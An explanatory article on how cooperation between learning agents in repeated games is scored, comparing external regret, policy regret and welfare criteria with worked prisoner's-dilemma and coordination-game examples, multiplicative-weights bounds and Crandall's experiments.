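# Scoring how well an agent cooperates with a partner: regret criteria and welfare criteria

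## Two agents, a repeated game, and what a score compares

In game theory, a repeated game is one in which the same players go through the same interaction many times, and each can react to what the other did before. Economists and biologists have long used repeated games to study when parties with partly different interests cooperate, and computer scientists now use them to study artificial agents. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, give the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which has to cope with people and with systems built by other companies. Such an agent usually cannot see how its partner works, so it has to decide what to do from the partner's behavior.

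Two families of criteria are in use for scoring how well an agent of this kind cooperates. Regret criteria compare what the agent earned with what it could have earned against the same partner. Welfare criteria measure how good the result was for both parties. The same behaviour can score well on one and badly on the other.

### The single round

A repeated game repeats a single round, called the stage game. In each round, two players each pick an action without seeing the other's pick, and a table gives both players' payoffs for every pair of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values the result.

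The most famous stage game is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two arrested robbers, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent. Keeping silent corresponds to "cooperate" and confessing to "defect". In the version used here, the first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the partner's:

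| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Agent defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

These payoffs come from Crandall's *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (2014). *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same table, so the two papers' numbers are directly comparable.

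An agent's best response is the choice that earns it the most, given what its partner does. In a single round of this game, the best response is always to defect, which earns 1 instead of 0.6 against a cooperator and 0.2 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The only equilibrium here is mutual defection, which earns each player 0.2, though each would earn 0.6 if both cooperated.

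An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Every outcome in this game except mutual defection is Pareto-optimal, including the two in which one player gets 1 and the other gets nothing, so a Pareto-optimal outcome can be unfair. If the players took turns exploiting each other, each would average 0.5 per round, less than the 0.6 they would get from mutual cooperation.

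The second example is a coordination game, in which the players' interests coincide completely:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Agent plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, neither player is tempted to leave (A,A), and neither action amounts to defecting. The players can still fail to reach (A,A), because (B,B) is also a Nash equilibrium. A player who switches to A while the other stays with B gets 0 instead of 1. In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random, playing A with probability one third, and average only two thirds. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) use this game in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* to make the point that two sensible learners with identical interests can still settle on the worse result.

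Some criteria compare a pair of agents with the equilibria that no other equilibrium beats for both players. In the coordination game, only (A,A) meets this condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection meets it because it is the stage game's only equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation would be better for both players. A standard based on such equilibria can therefore be demanding in one game and very lenient in the other.

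### Playing it again

An action is what a player does in one round. When the game repeats, each player can react to the history, which is the record of both players' actions so far. A strategy is a rule that specifies, for every possible history, either the player's next action or the probability of each action it could take.

A player has far more strategies than actions. With two actions per player, there are four possible histories after one round and sixteen after two. A strategy for a three-round game has to choose an action for each of 21 histories, counting the empty one at the start, so there are more than two million strategies (2 to the power 21) even without randomness. The meaning of "the best the agent could have done" therefore depends on whether the alternatives are two fixed actions or all the strategies.

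The length of the game matters too. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, since no later round remains in which to reward or punish the other. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. This argument, called backward induction, depends heavily on each player being certain that the other will reason the same way. It fails if the game goes on forever, or if each round leads to another only with some probability, because there is then no known last round to start from.

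Papers on scoring differ in how long the game lasts. Crandall has the agents play an unknown number of rounds, while Loftin and colleagues use a fixed number. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, let the game run forever and look at the long-run average payoff per round.

### Four partners

Four simple strategies for the prisoner's dilemma will serve as example partners. "Always cooperate" and "always defect" take the same action in every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous action. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and defects forever after that.

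Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are adaptive partners, meaning their actions depend on what the agent did earlier. The table gives an agent's average payoff per round over a game long enough that the payoffs from the opening rounds barely affect the average.

| Agent's strategy | vs always cooperate | vs always defect | vs tit-for-tat | vs grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
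| Always defect | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Grim trigger | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

No row is best in every column. The agent that does best against an unconditional cooperator does worst against tit-for-tat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more generally that no strategy comes first in every possible field of competitors. Tit-for-tat became famous by winning both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but it came fourteenth against fifty entries in a close replication some twenty years later.

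The two adaptive partners differ in a way the table does not show. Suppose the agent defects once, perhaps to find out which partner it has, and then goes back to cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 1, then 0 in the round of retaliation, and then 0.6 per round again, so it ends up with 0.2 less than if it had kept cooperating. Against grim trigger, it earns 1 and can never again earn more than 0.2 in a round. Loftin and Oliehoek concede that such an unforgiving partner may look artificial in cooperative settings, but they find it reasonable to imagine an agent that falls back on a safe but inferior strategy when its partner does not at first behave as expected.

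Repetition also changes which behaviour is in equilibrium. Two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue. With the payoffs above, the probability of another round must be at least two thirds; below that, a player gains by defecting in alternate rounds. Two unconditional defectors are also in equilibrium. The folk theorem, a classic result, implies that if the game is likely enough to continue, then for any share of rounds there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate in that share. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how well two agents cooperate from the fact that they are in equilibrium.

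### Three choices behind every score

Crandall notes that no metric for learning agents in repeated games is universally accepted. Most metrics measure the gap between the payoff actually earned and a chosen reference payoff, called the benchmark.

An agent that defects in all twenty rounds of a match against tit-for-tat earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other nineteen, for a total of 4.8. Its partner earns 0 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the others, for a total of 3.8. Whether these totals amount to a good performance depends on three choices.

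One difference between scores is whose payoff they count. A score may use only the agent's total of 4.8, only the partner's 3.8, or both. Loftin and colleagues use only the partner's payoff in what they call altruistic regret, which measures how far the partner falls short of an equilibrium payoff. The choice also determines what the scorer has to know. Loftin and Oliehoek can leave the partner's payoffs out of their model because their score doesn't use them. Counting both players' payoffs requires knowing both, on comparable scales.

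The benchmark also varies. It may be what the best single action would have earned, what the best strategy from some list would have earned, what the players would get in a particular equilibrium, or the best joint result in the payoff table. In the coordination game, an agent that matches a partner stuck on B has done as well as it could against those moves, but it has earned half of the best payoff in the table.

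The last and least visible choice is whether to assume that the partner would have acted differently if the agent had. In the twenty-round match, tit-for-tat cooperated once and defected nineteen times. If we hold those moves fixed, an agent that cooperated throughout would have faced nineteen defections, so defecting looks wise. But tit-for-tat defected only because the agent did. If we let its moves depend on the agent's, it would have cooperated in every round with a steady cooperator, which makes defecting look foolish.

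Regret criteria compare the agent's own payoff with the most that an alternative behaviour would have earned against the same partner. External regret holds the partner's recorded actions fixed, while policy regret lets the partner react to the alternative. Welfare criteria use a welfare function, such as the sum, to combine both parties' payoffs into one number. If they compare this number with anything, it is with the best the game allows, so they need no assumption about how the partner would have reacted.

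### What hangs on the choice

Scores have two main uses, and in both of them the choice of score decides which behaviour passes for cooperative.

When a designer uses a score as a training target, the agent learns whatever the score rewards. Liu and colleagues describe what happens when two learners in the prisoner's dilemma both try to keep their external regret low. Both meet that target, but on average their play settles on mutual defection, which earns them 0.2 each. Two tit-for-tat players would have earned 0.6 each.

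Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, trains towards a welfare score instead. He adds a planning agent that watches two learners and hands out extra rewards and penalties to raise the sum of their payoffs. In his prisoner's dilemma experiments, the planner led the learners to cooperate, whereas they had learned to defect without it. The comparison with Liu and colleagues is imperfect because Baumann's planner stands outside the game and can change the incentives, which an ordinary player cannot do.

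The other use is testing. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test for agents built on large language models, records among other things how often an agent cooperates, the sum of all players' payoffs, and how far that sum falls short of the best attainable. These indicators need not change together. Two agents stuck on (B,B) in the coordination game lose half the attainable total, but their cooperation rate is undefined because neither action is cooperative.

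*CoopEval* (2026), another test of language-model agents in social dilemmas, takes the position that an agent's performance in games like these can only be measured relative to a population of other agents. The long-run payoffs above support this for an agent's own earnings, since always defect ranks first in a population of unconditional cooperators and last in a population of tit-for-tat players.

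Baumann sees a further difficulty in the word "cooperation". In a prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative action is obvious. In more complex settings there are usually several ways to share the gains, and one party may think a split is fair while the other thinks it is exploitative. He also points out that any result depends on the opponent. No agent can bring about mutual cooperation with a partner that always defects, so a score that counted rounds of mutual cooperation would give every agent zero.

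## External regret: the best fixed reply to what the partner did

External regret compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned by taking the same action in every round, against the actions its partner actually took. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, motivate the comparison with a client who buys a sophisticated decision program, runs it for a while and then complains that some simple rule would have done better, the simplest being to take the same action every time.

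Write u(a, b) for the agent's payoff when it plays a and the partner plays b, aₜ and bₜ for their actions in round t, and T for the number of rounds. Then:

External regret = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)

The first term is the benchmark and the second is the agent's actual total. Dividing the difference by T gives the average regret per round.

### Six rounds by hand

Suppose two agents play the coordination game, where matching on A earns 2 and matching on B earns 1. The last two columns show what each fixed action would have earned against the same actions by the partner.

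| Round | Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | B | A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | A | B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | A | A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | B | A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | A | B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The best fixed action is A, with 6. The agent earned 2, so its external regret is 4, or about 0.67 a round.

The partner's average play gives the same regret. The partner chose A in half the rounds. Against a partner that picks A or B with equal probability, A earns an average of 1 per round and B earns 0.5, so A is the best response. The agent averaged a third, which is two thirds less per round, or 4 over six rounds. The two calculations always agree because a fixed action's total depends only on how often the partner played each of its actions. Allowing the fixed reply to be random would not raise the benchmark, since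 a random reply earns an average of what the single actions earn.

The order of the partner's actions therefore doesn't affect the benchmark, which makes it a modest one. If the partner strictly alternates between A and B, an agent that notices the pattern can match it every time and average 1.5. The best fixed action averages only 1, so this agent's regret is −0.5 a round. An agent that never notices the pattern and always plays A has zero regret, which counts as a good score.

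A benchmark that picked the best action separately for each round would be more demanding, but Blum and Mansour show that no agent can guarantee coming close to it. With N actions over T rounds, an adversary who sets the payoffs can always force a regret of at least T(1 − 1/N) against that benchmark, which is T/2 when there are two actions.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always the best response, an agent's external regret is 0.4 for each round in which both players cooperated, plus 0.2 for each round in which only the agent cooperated. An agent that always defects has zero external regret against every partner, while two agents that always cooperate each have a regret of 0.4 per round.

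### Consistency

An agent is consistent if it keeps its average external regret near zero against every partner. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) defines an agent as (δ, ε, T)-consistent if, whatever strategy the partner uses, its average external regret after T rounds is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. An older definition, used in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), requires the average regret to fall to zero or below, with probability one, as the number of rounds grows without limit.

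The property is also called Hannan consistency, after the statistician James Hannan, whose 1957 paper on repeated play showed how to achieve it. According to *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), few people besides his students knew the details of his work at first, possibly because of his cryptic style and notation. Computer scientists rediscovered the work in the 1990s, and the name may have first appeared in a 2001 paper by Hart and Mas-Colell.

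Fictitious play, which means playing the best response to the partner's average play so far, is not consistent. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point to cases in which two actions alternate as the better choice. Fictitious play can then keep choosing the action that is about to fail and lose in nearly every round, while either fixed action would have lost in only about half.

Blum and Mansour prove that this problem affects every deterministic agent, not only fictitious play. An adversary can work out the agent's next action and make only that action fail, so the agent loses every round. With N actions to choose from, the agent will have played some action in at most one round in N, and an agent that had always played that action would have lost only in those rounds. A consistent agent therefore has to randomise, which is why the definition includes a failure probability.

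Hannan's remedy was to add a little random noise to each action's running total before picking the action with the best total. The first version that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi analyse keeps the expected regret below 2√(TN), or about 89 for two actions and 1,000 rounds.

### Multiplicative weights

A method called multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, comes with a tighter guarantee. It assumes that payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

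1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After seeing the partner's action b, multiply the weight of every action a by exp(η u(a, b)), including the actions that were not picked. Then return to step 2.

An action's weight is exp(η G), where η is the learning rate and G is the total that the action would have earned so far. The agent is therefore most likely to choose the action that fictitious play would choose, but it always gives the other actions some probability.

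The standard learning rate is η = √(8 ln N / T). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi work with losses, so their exponent has a minus sign, which should become a plus for payoffs. Loftin and colleagues, in both 2023 and 2024, keep the minus sign with payoffs and give the rate as √(8 ln(N/T)). Both are slips, because the minus sign would favour the worst action and the square root has no real value once there are more rounds than actions.

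The next table shows the results of running the method against the partner from the six-round log. The payoffs are halved to fit between 0 and 1, and η is about 0.96.

| Round | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of A | Partner | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | B | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.62 | 0.38 | A | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2.62 | 1.62 | 0.62 | B | 0.19 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0.50 | A | 0.50 |
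| 5 | 6.84 | 2.62 | 0.72 | A | 0.72 |
| 6 | 17.89 | 2.62 | 0.87 | B | 0.06 |

The expected total is about 2.1. Always playing A earns 3 on the halved scale, so the expected regret is about 0.9. The agent in the original log had a regret of 2 on this scale.

The guarantee follows from tracking the sum of all the weights. This sum starts at N, and it ends no lower than the final weight of the best action, which is exp(η G*) if that action would have earned G* in total. In each round, the sum grows by a factor of at most exp(η g + η²/8), where g is the agent's expected payoff in that round. (This step uses a standard inequality due to Hoeffding.) Putting the two facts together, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives:

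Expected regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT / 8

The first term is large when the learning rate is low, because the agent is slow to favour good actions, and the second is large when the rate is high, because the agent overreacts to recent rounds. The standard rate makes the two terms equal, which gives the bound √((T/2) ln N).

For two actions and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 18.6, or 0.019 a round. It grows only with the square root of T, so the average shrinks as the match gets longer, to about 0.006 a round after 10,000 rounds. The bound also grows slowly with the number of actions, reaching about 59 for a thousand actions and 1,000 rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that no method can do essentially better in general.

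These figures are for expected regret, and an unlucky run of random choices can make the actual regret higher. With probability at least 1 − δ, bad luck adds at most √((T/2) ln(1/δ)). With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 rounds, this is about 38.7, which is most of the new total of 57.3. In a two-action game, multiplicative weights is therefore (0.05, 0.058, 1,000)-consistent.

The standard rate requires knowing T in advance. An agent that does not know T can use the number of the current round instead, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi state that the method is still consistent in the long run.

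### Stochastic regret, a weaker standard

Loftin and colleagues (2023) doubt that most real agents, including people, run anything like multiplicative weights. They find it more realistic that an agent models its partner from what it has seen and acts optimally given that model, as fictitious play does. They therefore define stochastic regret, which uses fictitious play as the benchmark instead of the best fixed action. This regret is the total fictitious play would have earned against the partner's recorded actions, minus what the agent earned.

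In the six-round log, fictitious play has no past moves to use in round 1, so it picks at random, for an expected payoff of 0.5. It plays B in round 2 and A in round 3, and earns 0 both times. In round 4 the two actions are tied, so it picks at random again, for an expected payoff of 1. It then plays A twice, earning 2 and 0. Its expected total is 3.5, so the agent's stochastic regret is 1.5, compared with an external regret of 4.

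Loftin and colleagues prove that stochastic regret never exceeds external regret. In each round, fictitious play picks the action with the highest total before that round. After the round, that action's total has risen by exactly what fictitious play earned, and the best total is at least as high. The benchmark for external regret therefore rises in every round by at least as much as the benchmark for stochastic regret.

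An agent with low external regret thus also has low stochastic regret, but the reverse does not hold. Fictitious play has no stochastic regret by definition, even when it loses nearly every round. If the partner changes its behaviour in a way that would have made fictitious play do badly, the agent may also do badly and still have low stochastic regret.

This leniency makes sense for a model of people, who may well assume that a partner will keep behaving as before. But Loftin and colleagues argue only that this is plausible, and they report no experiments on how people play. External regret remains the safer target for a designer who wants protection against any partner.

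### What the score offers

Computing external regret requires only a log of both players' actions and the agent's own payoff table. Researchers have also applied the measure to language models. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) examines how these agents behave in a repeated routing game when earlier rounds are presented to them in different ways, including one that lists past regret instead of past payoffs.

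An agent can also guarantee itself a low score with any partner, even if it can't see the partner's actions. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe consistent methods for agents that observe only their own payoff in each round.

Consistency also guarantees the agent a minimum average payoff. In the coordination game, the best response to any mix of A and B earns at least 2/3 per round, and it earns exactly 2/3 when the partner plays A a third of the time. A consistent agent therefore averages at least 2/3 minus its tolerance, even against a hostile partner. A payoff of 2/3 is a third of what the agent could have earned if both players had settled on A.

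### When both players have low regret

Low regret for both players also limits how the pair can play. The shares of rounds in which they played each pair of actions over a whole match form a distribution over joint actions. This distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action while the other's actions follow the distribution. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) notes that this condition matches external regret exactly. As both players' average regret falls to zero, the distribution approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

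The result applies to the record as a whole, and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) stresses that play may never settle down from round to round. The record also need not approach a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is independent of the other's. Two players of the coordination game who switch together between A and B have no positive regret, since each averages 1.5 and no fixed action would have averaged more than 1. But their choices are perfectly correlated, which is impossible in a Nash equilibrium of the single round.

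How informative the result is depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, constant mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium, because every round of cooperation adds to someone's regret. The coordination game has many, including playing (B,B) forever. Loftin and colleagues cite a theorem by Monnot and Piliouras that every coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player game is the long-run result of some pair of learners with vanishing regret. Low regret alone therefore doesn't show whether a pair found the good outcome or got stuck in a worse one.

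Some of these equilibria contain obvious mistakes. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives an example from a version of rock, paper, scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores -6 for both players. Suppose one player plays scissors against the other's paper in half the rounds, and they swap actions in the other half. Each averages 0. Always playing rock would also average 0, and always playing paper or scissors would do much worse because of the ties, so neither player has any external regret. But each player loses every time it plays paper, and would have won those rounds with rock.

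A stricter score, swap regret, detects this by measuring how much the agent would have gained by replacing one action with another wherever it occurred. If all players keep their swap regret low, their record of play approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria. The two sets are the same when each player has two actions, as in the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game.

When all players use the same suitable learning rule, their regret can grow far more slowly than √T, because each faces opponents whose behaviour changes gradually and is partly predictable. *Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) gave a bound that still grew with the logarithm of T. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) proved one of the first bounds that do not grow with T at all.

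*Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) has since lowered such a bound to 5,120 √n ln d for n players with up to d actions each. Its method is a variant of multiplicative weights that counts the latest round twice, as a forecast of the next one, and slows a player's learning when that player is doing unusually well. For two players with two actions each, the bound is about 5,000. This is lower than the ordinary √((T/2) ln N) only in matches longer than about 70 million rounds, so for now the improvement is mainly theoretical. Against an arbitrary partner, the √T rate still applies.

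### The partner's actions held fixed

All of these comparisons assume that the partner's actions would have stayed the same if the agent had acted differently. This is reasonable if the partner follows a fixed schedule, or if the "partner" is the weather, which forecasts don't affect. With an adaptive partner, the guarantees still hold for the recorded actions, but Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi warn that the benchmark is no longer what the agent would have earned by playing one action throughout.

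The six-round log shows how large the gap can be. The partner's actions fit either a fixed schedule or a partner that opens with B and then copies the agent's previous action. If the agent had played A throughout, it would have earned 6 against the fixed schedule. It would have earned 10 against the copying partner, which would have played B once and A five times. The agent's external regret is 4 in both cases.

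## Policy regret: allowing for the partner's reaction

Policy regret compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned if it had behaved differently from the first round and the partner had reacted to the new behaviour. For the six-round log, the agent's policy regret is 4 if the partner followed a fixed schedule and 8 if it copied the agent's previous move.

### Twenty rounds against tit-for-tat

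Crandall illustrates the difference with two agents that each play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. One always cooperates and the other always defects.

Tit-for-tat cooperates with the cooperator in all 20 rounds, so the cooperator earns 20 × 0.6 = 12. External regret is calculated by keeping the partner's 20 moves and changing only the cooperator's. Defecting against 20 cooperative moves would have earned 20, so the cooperator's external regret is 8, or 0.4 a round. Policy regret is calculated by replaying the match with an agent that always defects, which is the twenty-round match described earlier. That agent earned only 4.8, so the cooperator already played the best fixed action and its policy regret is 0.

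The defector earns 4.8 in total, an average of 0.24 a round. Its partner, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and defects in the other 19. Cooperating against those same moves would have earned 0.6 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so defecting was the best fixed action and the external regret is 0. But if the agent had always cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the agent would have earned 12. Its policy regret is therefore 12 − 4.8 = 7.2, or 0.36 a round.

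| Agent | Payoff per round | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0.24 | 0 | 0.36 |

### The definition

The name comes from Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. They work with losses, but the definition carries over to payoffs. Let bₜ(a) be the action that the partner would have taken in round t if the agent had played a in every earlier round. Then:

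Policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ(a)) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)

The formula for external regret has bₜ where this one has bₜ(a). If the partner ignores the agent, bₜ and bₜ(a) are the same action, so the two regrets are equal. If the partner randomises, both sums become averages over its random choices.

Arora and colleagues object that the benchmark for external regret describes an impossible situation when the partner is adaptive, because the partner would have to react to the agent's actual moves while the agent made different ones. They also point out that an algorithm can lower its external regret either by earning more or by provoking moves against which every alternative would also have done badly. An algorithm that does the second is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". For example, the defector in the 20-round match provoked the partner's defections by defecting itself, which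 cut the calculated value of always cooperating from 12 to 0.6.

The idea of policy regret is older than the name. Arora and colleagues credit a 2002 paper by Merhav and colleagues with the first algorithm for it. Loftin and Oliehoek call it adaptive regret, a term other authors use for something else, and Crandall calls it disappointment. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends policy regret to games whose state changes as the agents act.

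### Crandall's test for a score

Crandall learned of policy regret only after a journal had accepted his paper. His criterion, called disappointment, compares the agent with a list of "experts" rather than with fixed actions. An expert can be any strategy, including one that learns during the match.

Regret depends on which strategies are on the list. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates for 19 rounds and defects in the last earns 19 × 0.6 + 1 = 12.4. If the list includes this strategy, the steady cooperator's regret for the match is 0.4 instead of 0. If the list holds only the two fixed actions, an agent that plays this strategy has a regret of −0.4, because it earned more than either action would have.

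Crandall proposes that a good score should be "payoff comparable", meaning that for any partner, payoff table and match length, it rates one agent above another exactly when the first earned more per round. External regret fails this test in the 20-round match, where it ranks the defector first although the cooperator earned two and a half times as much. This happens because the benchmark depends on how the agent played. It is 20 for the cooperator and 4.8 for the defector.

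Policy regret passes this test. Its benchmark depends only on the partner, the match length and the list of alternatives, so here it is 12 for both agents. Each agent's regret is 12 minus its earnings, so the agent that earned more has lower regret.

This also means that policy regret ranks two agents with the same partner in the same order as their raw payoffs do. But it also lets us compare results across partners. An average payoff of 0.2 is the best possible result against an unconditional defector but a poor one against tit-for-tat, so policy regret is higher against tit-for-tat.

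### Crandall's comparison of learning algorithms

Crandall ran six learning algorithms against four partners in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken to see whether the problem also arises between learners. In his version of Chicken, the players get 0.84 each if both yield and nothing if both stand firm. If only one yields, that player gets 0.33 and the other gets 1. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and Crandall averaged the results of 50 matches for each pairing.

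Four of the six algorithms choose among experts:

- Exp3 is a relative of multiplicative weights that needs to see only its own payoffs.
- UCB1 favours experts that have done well or that it has tried too rarely to judge.
- EEE usually follows the expert with the best record and occasionally tries another.
- S has an aspiration level, which starts high and moves towards what it actually earns. It keeps an expert that meets this level and may replace one that falls short with a random choice.

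The other two, BR1 and BR2, estimate how the partner responds to the last one or two rounds and use that estimate to plan ahead. The partners were BR1, Exp3, S and WoLF-PHC, a reinforcement learner that adjusts faster when it is losing than when it is winning. Crandall calculated both regrets against the same list of experts, which contained twelve for the prisoner's dilemma.

| Partner | Prisoner's dilemma: lower external regret went with | Chicken: lower external regret went with |
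|---|---|---|
| WoLF-PHC | higher payoff | higher payoff |
| BR1 | higher payoff | no higher payoff |
| Exp3 | higher payoff | no higher payoff |
| S | lower payoff | lower payoff |

These tendencies are rough because there are only six algorithms per partner. But the result for S is the same in both games, and in the prisoner's dilemma the algorithms with higher regret earned substantially more against S. This is plausibly because S stops following experts that leave it with low payoffs, so an agent that exploits S's cooperation may soon find S following a less cooperative expert.

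Lower disappointment went with higher payoffs in all eight cases. The disappointment score is a constant minus earnings, so it must fall as earnings rise, and the pattern is not separate evidence for the score.

A larger experiment gives more evidence on whether external regret is a useful training target. Crandall tested Exp3, UCB1, EEE and S against twelve partners in ten games. Exp3 has a proven bound on its external regret, yet over 1,000 rounds it had the highest average disappointment of the four against every partner. The match length may partly explain this result, because proven bounds matter most in long matches and the algorithms had many experts to try.

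Crandall himself mainly blames the way the algorithms explore. They spend many early rounds cycling through poor experts, so a partner trying to learn from their behaviour sees no pattern to adapt to. To fix this, he adds a filter that estimates the most each expert could reasonably be expected to earn, starts with the most promising ones, and admits the others only when earnings fall short. With the filter, all four algorithms had an average disappointment below 0.05 after 1,000 rounds.

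### Why an agent sometimes cannot have both

An agent with low policy regret can still have high external regret, even though policy regret looks like the stricter standard. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) show in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that in some settings, every agent that does well by one measure does badly by the other.

Their example gives the agent two actions, which we can call "hold" and "break". The payoff depends on the agent's last three actions:

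| Last two actions | Current action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hold, hold | Hold | 1/2 |
| Hold, hold | Break | 1 |
| Anything else | Either | 0 |

After the first two rounds, an agent that always holds earns 1/2 a round, while one that always breaks earns nothing. Holding is therefore the best fixed action once we count its consequences, and the agent that always holds has no policy regret. But in any one of those rounds, it would have earned 1 by breaking, because it had held in the rounds before. External regret is calculated by adding up these payoffs, as if the agent could break every time and still have held in the previous two rounds. Its external regret is therefore 1/2 a round.

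To reduce this, the agent has to break whenever it has just held twice. After each break, it earns nothing for the next two rounds, whatever it does. Its best option is to repeat the cycle hold, hold, break, which earns 1 every three rounds. This agent has no external regret, but it averages 1/3 a round when holding every round would have averaged 1/2, so its policy regret is 1/6 a round.

Mixing the two approaches doesn't help. Suppose the agent holds after two holds in a share h of all rounds. Breaking would have raised its payoff by 1/2 in each of them, so its external regret is h/2 a round. The remaining rounds have an average payoff of at most 1/3, because each successful break comes with two rounds of zero payoff. The agent's average payoff is thus at most h/2 + (1 − h)/3, so its policy regret is at least (1 − h)/6. The two regrets can't both be near zero, because h would have to be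 near 0 for external regret and near 1 for policy regret.

The published proof contains a minor error, but its conclusion still holds. In the proof, agents with low external regret earn almost nothing, which is not true of the cycle. The table above follows the version in the paper's appendix. The version in the main text also rewards repeating the other action. In that version, an agent that plays each action twice before switching averages 1/2 and does well by both measures.

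Tit-for-tat creates the same conflict in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent with low external regret must almost always defect in that game, so it averages about 0.2 instead of the 0.6 that steady cooperation would have earned.

### Two slow learners

Arora and colleagues argue in the same 2018 paper that the conflict need not arise when the partner pursues its own payoff instead of trying to inflict regret. They prove this for stable partners, meaning those whose choice probabilities barely depend on the other player's last few actions.

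Multiplicative weights is stable because its weights change only slightly each round. With a learning rate of about 1/√T, replacing the other player's last m actions shifts its probabilities by at most m/√T in total. Replacing three actions in a match of 10,000 rounds shifts them by at most 0.03. Over the whole match, the shifts add up to at most m√T, so the average shift per round becomes negligible as the match gets longer. If two players both use stable methods with low external regret, neither one's recent actions affect the other much, and both also have low policy regret. Tit-for-tat is not stable, since changing one action reverses its next move.

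The theorem uses a narrower version of policy regret, which replaces only the agent's last m actions before each round. This makes no difference if the partner remembers only m rounds, but it can matter if the partner is a learner, because a learner's weights reflect the whole match.

In the coordination game, two players who use multiplicative weights and both start with a 10% probability of playing A will settle on (B,B). Changing the agent's last three actions would hardly affect the partner, so the narrower policy regret is low. But in a match of 1,000 rounds at the standard learning rate, if the agent always played A, the partner would be as likely to play A as B after about 30 rounds, and would soon play A nearly always. The agent would then have earned close to 2 a round instead of about 1, so its policy regret by the 2012 definition is close to 1 a round.

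Liu and colleagues make the related criticism that the theorem assumes partners are insensitive to recent history, an assumption that excludes much of what makes a partner adaptive.

### Policy equilibrium

Arora and colleagues define policy equilibrium, which plays the same role for policy regret as coarse correlated equilibrium does for external regret. In a policy equilibrium, no player would gain by switching to one fixed action, given how the other player would react to the switch.

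A policy equilibrium accounts for the partner's reaction by describing how each player responds as well as what it does. In the simplest case, each player has a rule that chooses its next action based on the other's last action. The equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of these rules. Together, the rules determine how each round leads to the next, and so how often each pair of actions can occur in the long run. In at least one of these long-run patterns, each player's payoff must be at least as high as it would be if that player repeated any single action forever while the other kept following its rule. Arora and colleagues prove that if both players have vanishing policy regret, their play approaches the set of patterns that meet this condition.

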